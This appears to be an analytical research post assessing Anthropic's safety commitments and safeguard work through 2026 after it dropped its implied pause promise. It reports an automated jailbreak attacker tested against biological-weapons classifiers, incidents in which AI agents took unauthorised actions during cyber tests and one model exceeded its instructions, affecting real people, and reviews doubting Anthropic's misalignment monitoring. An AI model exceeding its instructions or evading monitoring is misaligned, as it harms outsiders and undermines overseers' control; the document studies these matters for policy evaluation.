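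Money also affects which safeguards a developer can build. OpenAI can afford to spend a fifth more on some of its computing and postpone a valuable model for a few weeks, but a team of 30 like the one Painter described probably could not. There are too few leading developers to compare companies with similar wealth and models but different promises.

Copying narrows the gap between developers. It can also make a developer's own promise look more important than it was, if the company would have copied the safeguard anyway. The RSP's influence on OpenAI suggests that some of the effect of Anthropic's commitments may have been at its competitors, and a comparison between the companies would not show that effect.

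## Anthropic's safeguards after the pause promise was dropped

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept its existing safeguards but no longer faced a pause if new ones were late, so the following nine months are a rough test of the promise's effect.

### What each explanation predicts

If the threat of a pause had kept Anthropic working on safeguards, its effort should have weakened after it dropped the promise in February. It would have moved staff back to products, let security targets slip and released models before their safeguards were ready. Preparations against state-backed thieves should have declined most, because they were the most demanding requirement it withdrew.

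If declared goals matter most, as Karnofsky believes, we would expect Anthropic to have kept working on safeguards and followed its new goals. It would have finished the work it had publicly set a date for and given less attention to the rest.

Anthropic would probably also have kept working on safeguards if the real causes were employees' convictions, or pressure from customers or officials. But then its work would have followed events more closely than any published list of thresholds. It would have built safeguards in fields where it had no threshold, and worked hardest after something went wrong.

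Two things weaken this test. People hired to satisfy the old policy did not leave when Anthropic replaced it, so a decline in safeguards might take more than nine months to appear. Anthropic also still promises to keep its classifiers for biological weapons, so the fact that it has kept them is little evidence of whether the threat of a pause mattered.

### What replaced the promise

Williams and Freund describe three of Anthropic's promises that still apply whatever its competitors do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that can help make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors, it will describe their abilities and how it monitors them. Once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, it will pursue the relevant goals on its public list. Anthropic also promised to make a significant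 effort to match a competitor's better protections if the cost is similar.

Anthropic's public list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it, but it sets no other penalty. All full-time employees receive an unredacted version, so they can hold their managers to goals that outsiders cannot fully see.

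Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report explains how the models' abilities, the likely dangers and the protections fit together, and assesses the overall risk. It must also address any gap between Anthropic's protections and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic described its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 classifiers as an early version of a Risk Report.

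Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, but none of the revisions restored the implied promise to pause. One revision, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

### How Anthropic graded its goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and altered Roadmap goals, keeps their original wording and dates. Five of the goals set in February 2026 were no longer on the Roadmap by late October.

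| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Anthropic announced on April 2 that it had started two |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data, which helps staff detect misuse | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, with no public goal to follow it |
| Propose policies for governments | July 1, 2026 | Anthropic declared it met on July 8 |
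| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired on October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty's participants together | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence that a public target can work without a promise to pause. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal. It then built an automated attacker and tried it on three generations of biological weapons classifiers, using the eight questions from its bounties. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the attacker beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It needed one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, Anthropic itself judged the comparison, and the reported test covered only biological weapons, although the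 goal also mentioned chemical ones.

The Roadmap constrained Anthropic less on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic had planned to review a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's principles. It stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic disclosed this, but retired the goal 18 days after the target date and did not immediately replace it.

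The Roadmap item that came closest to preparing for state-backed hackers was one of its ambitious security projects. Staff were to work out how research would function under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. In May Anthropic moved the project's first deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on a broader goal, a long list of ordinary security improvements due by July 2027. It met the September deadline and built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but gave little attention to the physical controls.

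The security work that was delayed was the hardest, which a supporter of the old promise could cite in its defense. But by Karnofsky's account, such work lacked urgency even under the promise, and the ordinary improvements that took priority resemble the work he feared the promise had displaced. The delay may therefore have improved Anthropic's security in the short run, even if it slowed preparation for the most dangerous thieves.

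After finishing the report, Anthropic began a major project to improve how it retains data for some future models. It declined to set a public deadline, explaining that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". Anthropic evidently thinks that some safeguard work gets done without a published goal.

### Cyber safeguards without a threshold

Version 3.0 of the policy does not list cyber misuse among its risks. The old policy had no cyber threshold either, but it named hacking as an ability that Anthropic was actively assessing. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed this without explaining why, and suggest that the company may have come to think a catastrophe from hacking unlikely.

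Anthropic still built cyber safeguards after it dropped the pause promise. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access. Such cyber safeguards predate the announcement, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions them on the earlier Fable 5.

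This is good evidence that a developer will build a costly safeguard without an if-then commitment. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to separate the two versions, because it could sell advanced hacking help to defenders without offering it to everyone. The old RSP may still have helped indirectly. The ASL-3 plan of October 2024 already included real-time classifiers and looser safeguards for vetted partners. Once Anthropic had built these for biology, extending them to hacking would have been easier.

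The cyber safeguards do not seem to have been early, though. The Roadmap notes that Anthropic has seen sophisticated, coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage. Each request in such a campaign can look harmless, so blocking individual answers is not enough, and someone has to investigate patterns across many users. Anthropic aims to automate these investigations by January 2027, well after the first campaigns. In biology, by contrast, it had classifiers running before there was good evidence that its models could help a novice finish a weapon. A cyber threshold might have prompted an earlier start. But cyberattacks are common and biological attacks are rare, so a company would probably see cyber misuse first whatever its policy.

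Protections against hacking by the models were late. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

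Anthropic then paused some of its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which models train, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic built these protections after it had lost control of some of its agents, and no capability threshold required the pause.

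### The halt to general releases

On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson reports that the company had judged the classifiers not good enough for more capable models and had postponed some launches. It had also limited employees' use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.

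Amodei did not specify the standard or the kind of misuse. For biological weapons, the written policy requires Anthropic to keep its protections as rigorous as they are now, which is less demanding than improving them for each stronger model. Anthropic therefore seems to have held back models that its explicit promises would have allowed it to release. Mowshowitz had complained that the new policy contained "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases. That may be a fair reading of the text, but Anthropic delayed a release even though no such commitment required it to.

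The automated attacker may have contributed to this decision. It had just beaten the best human submissions against three generations of biological classifiers, which would give Anthropic a strong reason to improve the classifiers before its next launch. If so, a public goal led to a harder test, which led to a delay. But Amodei did not draw this connection, and the classifiers that fell short may have been the ones that detect hacking.

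The improved classifiers were not ready in time for Anthropic's planned launches, so the company is holding the models until the classifiers are ready. The classifiers should therefore be in place when the public gets access. To outsiders, the models and classifiers will appear to arrive together, as they did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but this time Anthropic disclosed that it had waited.

Without a written standard, outsiders can't predict the next such delay or check whether it was long enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a similar complaint about both companies' earlier pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

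### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. He said that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay.

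Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

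Both assessments can be right because they measure different things. Postponing the model gives security staff about six more weeks before its weights exist and can be stolen. But if Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, the postponement delays the next dangerous ability by only a few days, which is all the extra time the industry gets to prepare for it.

The same group expected more from another of Anthropic's steps, which the company has adopted only as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the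 frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Only someone who knew Anthropic's original training schedule could tell whether the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception, and both points are reasonable.

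The staff transfers are harder to dismiss. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The threat-of-a-pause explanation predicted the opposite.

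The delay also did no immediate damage to Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Karnofsky had feared that a pause under the old policy could badly hurt the business. But investors may tolerate a six-week delay much better than an open-ended halt, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they view even a six-week delay.

Amodei still supports thresholds that carry a penalty. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be an if-then commitment that binds every developer. He said he prefers it to limits on computing power because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. So he still seems to believe that a threatened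 pause speeds up safeguards, provided competitors face the same threat. Lifland's group prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research, and expects disputes over which models to block because the science of assessing their risks is immature.

### What outside reviewers found

More effort on safeguards does not guarantee adequate protection. METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

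*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

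Anthropic was therefore working harder on safeguards after February, but it had not shown that they would be enough for more capable models. METR's review counts in favour of the new arrangements, because METR would have had much less to criticise without the Risk Report.

METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold, which fits its argument that the threat of a pause had discouraged such admissions. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, though, the declaration was several months late.

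Williams and Freund had foreseen some of these problems. They first reacted badly to the rewrite because a pause would have drawn far more attention than a report admitting that the risk was unacceptable. They also objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact, and they feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

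They became more positive on closer study. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and the Roadmap gave outsiders specific near-term goals to check, whereas ASL-4 had remained undefined. They particularly valued that the Risk Reports covered internal models, because a model can be dangerous before its release. Their final verdict would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how its competitors responded.

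The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ was the highest of nine developers and had not changed since the previous winter, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. These grades cover many areas, from governance to current harms, so they can rule out a general collapse at Anthropic but not a decline in one kind of safeguard.

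### Events that could explain the continued effort

The largest complication is that the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports. The models returned on July 1. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) adds that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too.

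Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks, a penalty much like the one in its old policy, except that the government imposed it. Afterwards Anthropic had a strong reason not to give officials another excuse to intervene. The safeguards it added from June onwards are therefore not proof that public goals or employees' convictions would have been enough on their own to make it add them.

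The evidence from before June is more informative. In April Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, according to Fortune and Axios. Product teams paused new features, and Anthropic eventually blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Some of these engineers may have moved after the government acted, but the programme began about two months earlier. The programme also matches the Roadmap, since by early May Anthropic was diverting resources to its list of ordinary security improvements. That goal was not due for more than a year, so an approaching deadline does not explain why Anthropic moved so quickly.

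Axios also reports that each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous job. This was a small if-then rule, with delayed product features as the penalty. Anthropic still used the threat of delay to get security work finished after it had dropped its public promise to pause development, much like the pressure Joseph described in 2024.

Rising capability is another explanation for the increase in safety work, and it applies to the whole period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. More dangerous models would lead a worried company to do more under almost any policy. Safety work could therefore have increased after February even if the old promise had been useful, and it might have increased further had Anthropic kept the promise.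 OpenAI delayed models in the same months under a different policy, which also suggests that both companies were responding to the same causes.

Anthropic faced new pressures by November. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Days later, on November 19, Anthropic began trading on the stock market while more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. It announced the six-week delay less than two weeks later, and may have done so partly to answer its critics.

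None of these pressures closed the gap in protection against state-backed thieves. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold, and it had expected the old policy to require such protection at an earlier version of that threshold. Under the old rules, it would probably have had to choose between halting development and using its escape clause. Instead, it postponed one training run by six weeks. The end of the promise probably mattered more for protection against state-backed theft than for any other safeguard, although Karnofsky's account suggests that the promise had not been producing much progress on it.
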